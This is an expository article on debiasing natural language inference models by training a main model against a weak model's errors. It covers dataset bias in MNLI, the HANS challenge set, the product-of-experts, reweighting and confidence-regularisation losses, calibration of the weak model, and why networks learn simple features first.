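# Using the mistakes of undertrained and underparameterised models for debiasing

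## Dataset bias and the models used to detect it

Dataset bias is a correlation between a superficial feature of the examples and their labels that holds in the training data but not in the task at large. A model that learns the correlation scores well on test data from the same source but fails elsewhere. One family of remedies uses two models. Researchers deliberately keep the first weak by giving it few parameters or little training, and they treat its correct answers as probably a product of the bias. They then train a second, stronger model to concentrate on the examples the first got wrong. Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and a large share of them concern one language-processing task, natural language inference.

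### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, or "neutral" if neither follows. The usual training corpus is MultiNLI, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It contains 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

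Workers can quickly write a contradiction by negating something, and an entailment by reusing the premise. For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", one worker wrote "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", which is labelled a contradiction. For "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", a worker wrote "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11", which is labelled an entailment. Both labels are right, but a model can predict them without comparing what the two sentences mean, by associating "didn't" with contradiction and shared words with entailment.

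In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured the first kind of shortcut by training fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 53.9% of MNLI's test pairs right, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, an older corpus whose premises are image captions, it got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested ten datasets and found that hypothesis-only models significantly beat the majority guess on six. Gururangan and colleagues found that words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, but even the most telling words occur in a small share of sentences, so the classifier's accuracy comes from adding up many small cues.

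A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect word overlap, because measuring it requires the premise as well. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can account for them with a negation shortcut and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

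### What counts as bias

Nothing is wrong with the word "not". He, Zha and Wang (2019) make this precise in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They split an input *x* into biased features *b(x)* and a remainder *g(x)*, and assume that the two are independent of each other once the label *y* is fixed. With *p* for probabilities in the training data and *q* for probabilities at test time, dataset bias is the case in which

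*p(b(x)) = q(b(x))*, but *p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x))*,

while the relation between *g(x)* and *y* stays as it was. Negations are as frequent as before; what they imply about the label has changed. This is also why deleting the offending words is a poor cure, since a sentence without its "not" means something else.

The remainder *g(x)* corresponds to what this literature calls a core feature, which determines the label wherever the task is posed. In NLI, it is the meaning of the two sentences taken together. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of an image classifier for cars, where the body of the car is a robust cue and a highway in the background is a spurious one.

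An example is bias-aligned if following the biased feature gives the right label, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one. The girlfriend pair is bias-aligned. Another MNLI pair has a premise about 8 million dollars for emergency housing and the hypothesis that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". Its label is neutral, so it conflicts with the negation bias. In the training set, the pair "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency" conflicts with the word-overlap bias. The same pair can be aligned with one bias and conflict with another.

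Much of the difficulty is that conflicting examples tend to be scarce. In the MNLI training split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments that contain a negation word. A model could get all of these wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

For the same reason, a single accuracy figure is not enough. In-distribution accuracy is measured on test data drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data where the bias is absent or reversed. New subject matter alone does not make a test out-of-distribution in this sense. MNLI has a "mismatched" test set from genres absent from the training data, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same kind of instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier still reached 52.3% accuracy on it.

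### The datasets

To measure out-of-distribution accuracy, researchers build challenge sets, which are test sets on which a model that relies on a known bias fails. The one for word overlap in MNLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues. It targets three versions of the shortcut, which assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, any contiguous part of it, or any complete clause or phrase within it. The first version fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all.

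They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pre-trained language model that was then state of the art. All four almost always answered "entailment". Where that answer was wrong, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, and BERT got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right. Expert annotators scored 97% on a sample. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in equal numbers, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. An ordinary BERT typically has an overall score in the low sixties, which is close to that baseline.

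The other datasets in this literature follow the same plan.

| Training data | Task | Biased feature | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation in the hypothesis; words shared with the premise | HANS for shared words; "hard" subsets for cues in the hypothesis |
| FEVER | Does evidence from Wikipedia bear out a claim? | Wording of the claim | Symmetric set, in which each claim occurs with each label |
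| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do two questions ask the same thing? | Shared words | PAWS, pairs that share nearly all their words, many with different meanings |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Closeness to words from the question | Adversarial SQuAD, with a distractor sentence added to the passage |
| Coloured MNIST | Recognise a handwritten digit | Colour of the digit | Digits in colours that no longer match the label |
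| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Birds on the opposite background |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Blond hair or not? | Gender of the person | Blond men, who are rare in training |

Gururangan and colleagues created the "hard" subsets by collecting the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three full NLI models they re-examined scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI's matched test set and 64.1% on the hard part. They were already using a restricted classifier's errors to sort examples, though only for testing.

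The usual measure for Waterbirds and CelebA is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining each label with each value of the biased feature. The same measure works for MNLI, with negation as the feature. The group with the lowest accuracy is not necessarily the smallest. In MNLI the smallest group is entailment with negation, but according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

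### Bias models built by hand

Gururangan et al. warned against using a hypothesis-only classifier to filter easy examples out of the training set. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which is a new bias. As a baseline, He et al. removed the training examples that a hypothesis-only model predicted correctly, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 65.5%.

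Three groups proposed, at about the same time, to keep all the data instead and change what the main model gains from it. The main model is the one to be made robust and used at test time. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues first train a bias model on only the suspect features. They then freeze it and train the main model in combination with it, typically by multiplying the two models' class probabilities (a product of experts), so that the main model gains little from relearning what the bias model already predicts. They discard the bias model at test time. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models together and prevent the bias model's own loss from changing any parameters the two share.

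Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so a bias model that does well on the hypothesis alone must be exploiting something else. He et al. built three bias models for NLI: a BERT that reads only the hypothesis, a bag-of-words model that ignores word order, and a classifier on handcrafted features such as overlap, negation and difference in length. For HANS, Clark et al. used a linear classifier with five features, all measuring how closely the words of the two sentences match. For FEVER, Karimi Mahabadi et al. used a model that reads only the claim.

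Debiasing with a bias model worked, within limits. On FEVER's symmetric test set, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering its in-distribution accuracy. On HANS, Clark and colleagues raised it from 62.4% to 69.2% by reweighting, which gives an example's loss less weight the more confident the bias model is in the right label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the approach, combining a hypothesis-only model with a main model on SNLI, and the top cues for contradiction are again "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

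These methods require someone to know about the bias in advance, though how much they must know varies. For a hypothesis-only classifier, they need to know only that the bias is in the hypothesis, and the classifier can find cues there that no one would have listed. *HypoNLI* (2020), for example, mentions that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing the phrase "video games" had the label contradiction. Handcrafting features for HANS requires knowing the shortcut itself. Some of the gains also depend on knowledge of the test data. Clark and colleagues' bias model for SQuAD scores sentences by the words they share with the question. When they excluded pronouns and numbers, because the distractor sentences never repeat those from the question, their best method's gain on one version of Adversarial SQuAD grew from 5.8 points to 9.3. They acknowledge that they had also tuned that method on the test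 set because they had no other suitable data.

The evidence conflicts on whether a bias model for one shortcut protects against another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against cues in the hypothesis and got 60.4% on HANS, no better than the 61.9% of an ordinary BERT. He and colleagues also used a hypothesis-only model, but their BERT improved a great deal on HANS, especially on the lexical-overlap part, where its F1 score for non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 79.8. This result deserves some caution, because HANS scores vary widely between training runs and He and colleagues give no spread. On the other two parts of HANS, debiasing with their handcrafted overlap features worked clearly better than debiasing with the hypothesis-only model. Protection against a shortcut that the bias model does not represent is unreliable at best. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues could cover both biases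 by training two bias models at once, but this again only works if someone has already found both.

Identifying a dataset's biases takes time, even for MNLI, one of the most closely studied datasets in the field. MNLI appeared in 2017, the reports on hypothesis cues followed in 2018, and HANS followed in 2019. All three groups named the dependence on prior knowledge as the next problem to overcome.

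### A weak model in place of a designed one

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed dropping the step of designing the weak model around a known bias. Its weak model receives the whole input, both premise and hypothesis, and trains on the ordinary labels with the ordinary loss. A model kept from learning the full task is expected to rely on whatever superficial features predict the label, and so to pick up the bias without guidance. The main model then trains against this weak model much as before.

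A correct answer from a weak model is less clear evidence of bias than one from a classifier that never received the premise. That classifier lacked information the task requires, but the weak model had the full input and might have learned part of the actual task. The weak-model method therefore relies on the claim that models learn superficial features first or with the least capacity, whereas the older method relied on restricting the input.

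There are two ways to make such a model weak. An underparameterised model has too few parameters or layers to represent the full task, and usually trains to completion on all the data. Sanh and colleagues used a two-layer model with 4 million parameters alongside a main model, BERT-base, with 110 million. An undertrained model has enough capacity for the task but trains on few examples or for few steps. In parallel work, Utama and colleagues (2020) used the same architecture as their main model and trained it on 2,000 random examples from MNLI. With more training, that weak model would become an ordinary BERT.

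## How a weak model's errors reshape the main model's training

Training has the same two stages as with a bias model built by hand. First, the weak model is trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right label, and then frozen. Second, the main model is trained against the frozen weak model, which is discarded at test time.

Freezing the weak model prevents the main model's loss from changing it. If that loss could update both models, they would learn to fit the labels jointly, and nothing would keep the shortcut in the weak model and the task in the main one. Even when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at once, the bias model learns only from its own loss.

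The weak model can therefore affect the main model only through the probability it assigns to each label for each example. This literature repeatedly uses three losses based on these probabilities.

### Three losses

Take an input *x* whose right label is *y*. Write *W(k)* for the probability that the weak model gives to label *k*, and *M(k)* for the main model's. A product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two and renormalises:

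*E(k) = W(k) · M(k) / Σⱼ W(j) · M(j)*

The loss is *−log E(y)*, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, the raw scores that a network outputs before a softmax turns them into probabilities. He and colleagues rewrite this loss in a way that makes its effect easier to see. Up to a constant, it equals

*−log M(y) + log Σⱼ W(j) · M(j)*

The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy. The right-hand term is large when both models assign high probability to the same labels, so the loss penalises the main model for matching the weak model's predictions.

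Reweighting is simpler. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by one minus the weak model's probability for the right label:

*−(1 − W(y)) · log M(y)*

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a steeper version, the debiased focal loss, which squares the weight. If the bias model gives an example's correct label a probability of 50%, the example counts for a quarter instead of a half. With their bias models, neither this loss nor product of experts (PoE) was better on every test set. The focal loss gained more than PoE on the hard part of SNLI (2.5 points against 1.6, with BERT) and less on FEVER's symmetric test set (7.5 against 9.8).

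Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation, which needs a third model. This "teacher" has the same architecture as the main model and trains on the full dataset in the ordinary way. The main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities *T(k)* instead of the labels, after a correction that flattens them. With *β = W(y)*, the target is

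*S(k) = T(k)^(1−β) / Σⱼ T(j)^(1−β)*

and the loss is *−Σₖ S(k) · log M(k)*. If the weak model gives the right label almost no probability, the exponent is close to 1 and the main model copies the teacher. If the weak model is nearly certain of the right label, the exponent is close to 0 and the target is almost uniform.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two labels, positive and negative, and the correct one is positive. Each model then needs a single logit, *m* for the main model and *w* for the weak one. The function *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))* turns a logit into the probability of the positive label, so a logit of +4 gives 98%, 0 gives 50% and −4 gives 2%.

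Training depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with *m*. A negative gradient means that training raises *m*, and its size measures how strongly the example affects *m*. The gradient is *σ(m) − 1* for ordinary cross-entropy, *σ(m + w) − 1* for PoE, and *(1 − σ(w)) · (σ(m) − 1)* for reweighting.

| Weak model | PoE, *m* = 0 | Reweighting, *m* = 0 | PoE, *m* = 5 | Reweighting, *m* = 5 |
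|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct (*w* = +4) | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Uncertain (*w* = 0) | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Certain and wrong (*w* = −4) | −0.98 | −0.49 | −0.27 | −0.007 |

Sanh and colleagues describe the three rows as the regimes of PoE training. When the weak model is certain and correct, the combined prediction is already right, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When the weak model is uncertain, it adds nothing to the product, and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. When it is certain and wrong, the main model has to overcome the error as well as fit the label, and at *m* = 0 the gradient is nearly twice as large as in ordinary training.

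The two losses differ most in the bottom right of the table. At *m* = 5 the main model already gives the right label a probability of 99.3%, so the example's gradient in ordinary training is only −0.007. Under PoE, the weak model's −4 is added to the 5, which lowers the combined prediction to *σ(1)*, or 73%, and makes the gradient about forty times as large. Reweighting can't enlarge a gradient, because its weight never exceeds 1, so an example has almost no effect on training once the main model confidently predicts the right label.

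PoE and reweighting also differ when the main model misclassifies an example that the weak model gets right. At *m* = −5 and *w* = +4, the PoE gradient is −0.73 and the reweighting gradient is −0.02. Reweighting ignores bias-aligned examples whatever the main model predicts, while PoE ignores them only if the main model is not too confidently wrong about them.

With three labels, PoE and reweighting also differ in how they treat the wrong labels. Sanh and colleagues' small weak model misread an MNLI pair in which the premise has Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The right label is entailment, but the weak model predicted contradiction. Suppose it gave contradiction 90% and the other labels 5% each, while the main model still gave each label a third. PoE would push the main model's entailment logit up with a gradient of 0.95, and push contradiction down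 with 0.90 and neutral down with only 0.05. Reweighting would push entailment up with 0.63 and both wrong labels down with 0.32 each. Reweighting uses only the weak model's probability for the right label, so it loses the information that the shortcut suggests contradiction in particular.

Confidence regularisation uses the weak model to change the main model's target. If the teacher's logit is 4, the target for the positive label is 52% when *w* = +4, 88% when *w* = 0 and 98% when *w* = −4. If the weak model gets an example right with *w* = +4 and the main model is at *m* = 5, the main model receives a gradient of +0.48, which makes it less confident. PoE and reweighting can stop raising the right label's logit on an example, but they never lower it.

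All three methods need some examples that the weak model gets wrong. Sanh et al. confirmed that MNLI has many that the weak model gets wrong with high confidence. When they added an artificial cue that almost always matched the label, few such examples remained, and the accuracy of the model trained with PoE fell. The small gradients on all other examples also slow training. He et al. trained BERT for eight epochs with PoE, compared with four for ordinary training.

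### What the main model converges to

Gradients describe single steps. Where the steps lead follows from a basic property of cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Write *P(k | x)* for the true probability of label *k* given the input, in the training distribution. PoE applies cross-entropy to the combined prediction, so the loss is lowest when

*W(k) · M(k) / Σⱼ W(j) · M(j) = P(k | x)*

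The denominator is the same for every label, so *M(k)* must be proportional to *P(k | x) / W(k)*. In logits,

*mₖ = log P(k | x) − log W(k) + c*

where *c* does not depend on the label. The main model ends up with the true log-probabilities minus the weak model's. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, start from this result. It assumes enough data and a main model flexible enough to reach the minimum, so a real training run only approximates it.

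The formula does not distinguish dataset bias from the task, so the main model unlearns whatever the weak model has learned, including any part of the real task. If the weak model predicted *P(k | x)* perfectly, the main model would give every label the same probability. Overconfidence in the weak model is worse, because it can push the main model towards the wrong label. Suppose the positive label has a true probability of 90% and the weak model gives it 98%. The logits are about 2.2 and 3.9, and the difference is −1.7, so the main model gives the positive label about 16%. It therefore gets the example wrong, where ordinary training would have got it right.

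Both effects appear in experiments. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues took a main model trained with PoE against a handcrafted overlap model and added the overlap model back at test time. Accuracy on MNLI returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but so did the poor score on HANS, as expected if the main model had learned the correct prediction minus the shortcut's contribution. When Sanh and colleagues used a much stronger model, with 41 million parameters, as the weak model, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, which is below chance.

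The same reasoning gives the optimum for reweighting, where *M(k)* is proportional to *P(k | x) · (1 − W(k))*. With two labels this is the same as the PoE optimum, because one minus the probability of one label is the probability of the other. The two losses then differ only in how training reaches that optimum, though the difference can be large for a network trained for a few epochs. With three labels the optima differ, as an experiment by Clark and colleagues illustrates. They added a token to each MNLI hypothesis that matched the right label only 3% of the time, so that a model could use it to rule one label out. A bias model then gives the other two labels about 48.5% each. Dividing by those probabilities, as PoE does, removes the cue entirely. Under reweighting, almost every example gets the same weight of about 0.5, so training barely changes. By the formula, a main model with no other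 evidence would still give the excluded label only 5.5% instead of a third. Clark and colleagues found that reweighting performed poorly on this data.

Confidence regularisation flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the target can come close to uniform but cannot favour a label that the teacher ranked lower. Training therefore doesn't push the main model to reverse a correct answer, which probably explains why this method reduces in-distribution accuracy so little. With the handcrafted overlap model, Utama and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% while its accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed at 84.3%. PoE reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's test set.

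Only part of that gain comes from the weak model. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, with no weak model involved, already gave 64.4% on HANS. The teacher is also an ordinary model that has learned the shortcuts, and where it gets a bias-conflicting training example wrong, the main model learns the same error. The method had much less effect on QQP, where shared words are a very strong cue. The overlap model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the QQP training examples, compared with 12% for MNLI, so a large share of the QQP targets were nearly uniform. Accuracy on PAWS pairs that are not duplicates rose from 9.8% to 19.8%, while PoE raised it to 49.9%. On the duplicates, PoE lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation lowered it only to 91.0%.

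### When subtracting the weak model is justified

Subtracting the weak model's log-probabilities is only useful if what remains is the task. Clark and colleagues give the conditions under which it is. They make the same assumption as He and colleagues, that the biased features (*bias*) and the rest of the input (*rest*) are independent once the label is fixed. Applying Bayes' rule to the full input gives

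*P(k | x) ∝ P(k | rest) · P(bias | k, rest)*

By the independence assumption, *rest* drops out of the right-hand factor, leaving *P(bias | k)*. Applying Bayes' rule again to that factor gives

*P(k | x) ∝ P(k | rest) · P(k | bias) / P(k)*

If the weak model's output is exactly *P(k | bias)*, dividing by it leaves *P(k | rest) / P(k)*. When all labels are equally common, as in MNLI, *P(k)* is a constant, and the main model converges to *P(k | rest)*, a prediction from everything except the bias. Clark and colleagues leave *P(k)* out of their loss. In their visual question-answering data, some answers are much more common than others, but they wanted the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway.

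The argument fails if the rest of the input shows when the bias is reliable. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding a token to the start of each hypothesis and a "0" or "1" to the end. In 80% of the examples, the starting token matched the label nine times out of ten and the hypothesis ended in "0". In the other 20%, the starting token was random and the hypothesis ended in "1". Their bias model used only the starting token, so it gave the indicated label a probability of about 79% in both cases. The main model also saw the ending, and it learned to subtract the bias model's misplaced confidence when the hypothesis ended in "1". In those examples it became biased in the opposite direction, giving the indicated label a probability of 22.5% on average, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

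Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned mixin, multiplies the bias model's log-probabilities by a factor *g(x)* that the main model learns for each input. On this data the factor went to 0 after a "1" and to about 1.9 after a "0", and the indicated label got 34.5%. However, the main model can also learn the bias itself and set *g(x)* to 0 everywhere. Clark and colleagues counter this with a penalty, whose strength has to be tuned.

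Real data probably violates the assumption to some degree. A worker who writes a contradiction by inserting "not" flatly denies the premise, while one who avoids negation might change a place or a number instead. So even among contradictions, the cue is correlated with how the sentence contradicts the premise.

The other condition, that the weak model's output equals *P(k | bias)*, is the more doubtful of the two for weak models that receive the whole input. He et al. conceded that even their bag-of-words model captures some of the sentences' meaning.

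### Softening the effect

One way to limit the damage is to add some ordinary cross-entropy to the PoE loss:

*−log E(y) − λ · log M(y)*

Sanh and colleagues set *λ* to 0.3. The extra term restores some gradient to the examples that the weak model gets right. At *m* = 0 and *w* = +4, the gradient changes from −0.02 to −0.17, while in the bias-conflicting case at *m* = 5 and *w* = −4 it hardly changes. The term also changes where the main model settles. In the example above, with a true probability of 90% and a weak model at 98%, pure PoE left the main model at 14% for the positive label. With *λ* = 0.3 it settles at about 61%, which is still underconfident but favours the positive label.

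Raising *λ* moves the main model back towards ordinary training. On MNLI and HANS, Sanh and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy rose with *λ* and robustness fell. The trade-off was milder on SQuAD, where adding cross-entropy at *λ* = 0.3 improved on pure PoE even on the adversarial questions. They suspect that the weak model there had learned something useful and that the main model should keep some of it.

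The alternative is to weaken the weak model's influence as training proceeds. In their work on undertrained weak models, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, anneal its probabilities towards uniform. At step *t* of *N* they replace *W(k)* with

*Wₜ(k) = W(k)^αₜ / Σⱼ W(j)^αₜ*, where *αₜ = 1 − t(1 − a)/N*

The exponent *αₜ* starts at 1 and falls linearly to a chosen minimum *a* over training. With two labels, it multiplies the weak model's logit, so with *a* = 0.8, the value used in the main experiments, a logit of −4 shrinks to −3.2 by the end of training. With *a* = 0, the weak model's probabilities end up uniform. The PoE loss is then ordinary cross-entropy, and reweighting gives every example the same weight.

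They tested the limits of annealing by training on QQP with the reweighting loss and lowering *a* from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. The score on PAWS fell as *a* fell. They judged the trade-off with in-distribution performance reasonable down to 0.6, but at 0 the main model performed at the level of an ordinary BERT. A main model that has spent most of its training on the harder examples can still pick up the shortcut late, once the bias-aligned examples regain their full weight. QQP is a severe test because overlap features alone predict almost 80% of its training labels, and the effect might be milder on a dataset with a weaker cue.

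Sanh and colleagues point out that adding a cross-entropy term has much in common with annealing, because both mix in the ordinary gradient. The added term does this at a constant rate throughout training, while annealing mixes in more of it towards the end.

### How confident the weak model should be

All these losses use the weak model's probabilities, so two weak models that make the same mistakes can affect training very differently. Suppose a weak model on a three-label task always gives its chosen label 40% and the other two labels 30% each. Reweighting then gives nearly the same weight to the examples the model gets right (0.6) and those it gets wrong (0.7).

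When Utama and colleagues trained their weak model for one pass over 5,000 examples of MNLI with an artificial cue added, most of its predictions had a confidence of around 0.4. Three passes over 2,000 examples made it far more confident. They therefore looked for settings that would make the weak model overconfident, with more than 90% of its predictions having a confidence above 0.9 but only 60% to 70% accuracy on the training examples it has not seen.

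Xiong and colleagues argue that overconfidence in the weak model is harmful, so they want it to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a label 80% probability, that label is correct about 80% of the time. One of their theorems shows that, with two labels, the PoE optimum disagrees with the best possible in-distribution prediction exactly when the weak model gives that prediction a higher probability than it truly has, as in the earlier case of 98% against 90%.

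Their other theorem concerns robustness. It applies to all the examples to which the weak model assigns the same probability, assuming that the biased features predict the label about equally well in each of them. Once the gap between the assigned and the actual probability exceeds a threshold, the main model agrees less often with the label that the core features favour as the gap widens. The threshold is lower when the core features leave more doubt about the label, as in NLI, where annotators often disagree.

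They therefore insert a calibration step between the two training stages. The simpler of their two methods, temperature scaling, divides all the weak model's logits by a number *τ* chosen to fit the labels. This is the same operation as annealing with *τ = 1/α*, except that *τ* stays fixed. The other method, Dirichlet calibration, fits a full linear transformation of the log-probabilities.

Xiong and colleagues applied temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration to a weak model trained on 2,000 MNLI examples, following Utama and colleagues, and found that it was overconfident. Under PoE, calibrating the weak model raised the main model's accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 82.1% with temperature scaling and 82.3% with Dirichlet calibration. Accuracy on HANS rose from 69.0% to 69.9% and 70.7%, respectively. The evidence is stronger for the recovery of in-distribution accuracy, since the MNLI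 improvement is well outside the spread between their five runs, while the HANS gains are smaller than the uncalibrated runs' standard deviation of 2.4 points. The HANS comparison is also not entirely clean, because they stopped the calibrated runs one epoch early after seeing them converge faster on the challenge set.

A control case supports the theorem on in-distribution accuracy. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so calibrating it made it more confident, and the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.9% and 82.7% with PoE. On images, where the bias model was a network restricted to small patches, calibration made no consistent difference. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less open to dispute, which by their theory would make calibration errors matter less. They did not test this.

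The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Utama and colleagues rejected a weak model whose probabilities barely varied, while Xiong and colleagues corrected one whose probabilities were too extreme. In the worked example, a temperature of 2 would turn weak logits of +4 and −4 into +2 and −2. At *m* = 0, the gradient on the bias-conflicting example would shrink only from −0.98 to −0.88, while the one on the bias-aligned example would grow from −0.02 to −0.12. Most of the contrast would remain, and the main model could learn from more of the data. However, calibration would also make the gradient on the bias-conflicting example fade sooner as *m* grows. At *m* = 5, it would be −0.05 instead of −0.27.

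However, calibration cannot make a weak model's output a measure of bias, because it only matches the model's confidence to how often the model is right, regardless of why. If a weak model is right on 80% of some group of examples because it has learned part of the task, even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80% leads the main model to unlearn that part.

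## Why weak models are expected to learn superficial features

The expectation that a weak model learns the bias and little else rests on two claims, which papers on debiasing often conflate. For undertrained models, the claim is that networks learn simple features before complex ones. For underparameterised models, it is that a small network can represent only simple features, however long it trains. Both arguments also require the biased feature to be easier to learn than the core feature.

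### The order in which networks learn

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a two-layer network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the examples varied in difficulty no more than chance would produce. The easy examples in real data therefore seem to share patterns that a network learns within one pass. In another experiment, they gave part of the training set random labels, and validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it memorised the random labels.

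This is evidence that networks learn patterns shared across examples before they memorise individual examples. But core features and shortcuts are both shared patterns, and this evidence does not show which of them networks learn first.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, studied the order of patterns directly. They measured how much of a partly trained network's performance a linear classifier could account for. If *F* is the network's prediction, *L* the linear classifier's and *Y* the label, the measure is

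*μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)*

Here *I(F; Y)* is mutual information, the amount of information *F* gives about *Y*, and *I(F; Y | L)* is the amount *F* adds once *L* is known. If the network has learned nothing beyond the linear classifier, the subtracted term is zero and the linear classifier accounts for all the information *F* gives about *Y*.

One of their four tasks was to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into two groups, the first five classes and the last five. When the network had just caught up with the best linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of its performance. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The network later improved well beyond the linear classifier, but the part it had learned early did not shrink. If the same is true of shortcuts, further training adds to them without replacing them.

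They then replaced the linear classifier with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, and compared each with an 18-layer network as the latter trained. Each shallow network accounted for nearly all of the deep network's performance up to some point in training, after which the part it accounted for levelled off. This happened earlier for shallower networks. The experiment connects the two claims, because what a large network has learned early in training resembles what a smaller one can learn. The connection is loose, though, because the phases were less distinct for four and six layers than for two, and because the shallow networks were trained to imitate the finished deep network, while an underparameterised weak model trains on the original labels.

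### Complex features that networks never learn

A network may also fail to learn the complex feature at all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure exactly how simple each feature was. Their measure was the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if positive values mean one class and negative values the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

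One dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out what a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which removed its relationship to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others together changed almost nothing. Similarly, when they trained a network on images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, a zero with a car and a one with a truck, it used only the digit. In another dataset, they made the simple feature the worse predictor by blurring it for 10% of the examples. This limited any classifier relying on it to 95% accuracy, while the five-band features still allowed 100%, but networks still relied on the simple feature.

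One explanation is that the gradient of cross-entropy loss almost vanishes once the model is confident of the right label, as in the worked example above. If a simple feature alone raises the logit from 0 to 5, the training signal for every other feature in that example becomes about 75 times weaker. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how common features slow the learning of rare ones.

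*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features that a network never learns. In its demonstration, a two-layer network separates two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate them, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line is just possible, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser made no difference. The paper also has a theorem for two features whose learning is coupled, with strengths *s₁* > *s₂*. It applies to a linearised network, an approximation for very wide networks in which the output is a linear function of the parameters. If *z₂* is the fully trained network's response to the weaker feature, then

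*dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0*

so making the dominant feature stronger reduces what the network finally learns about the other.

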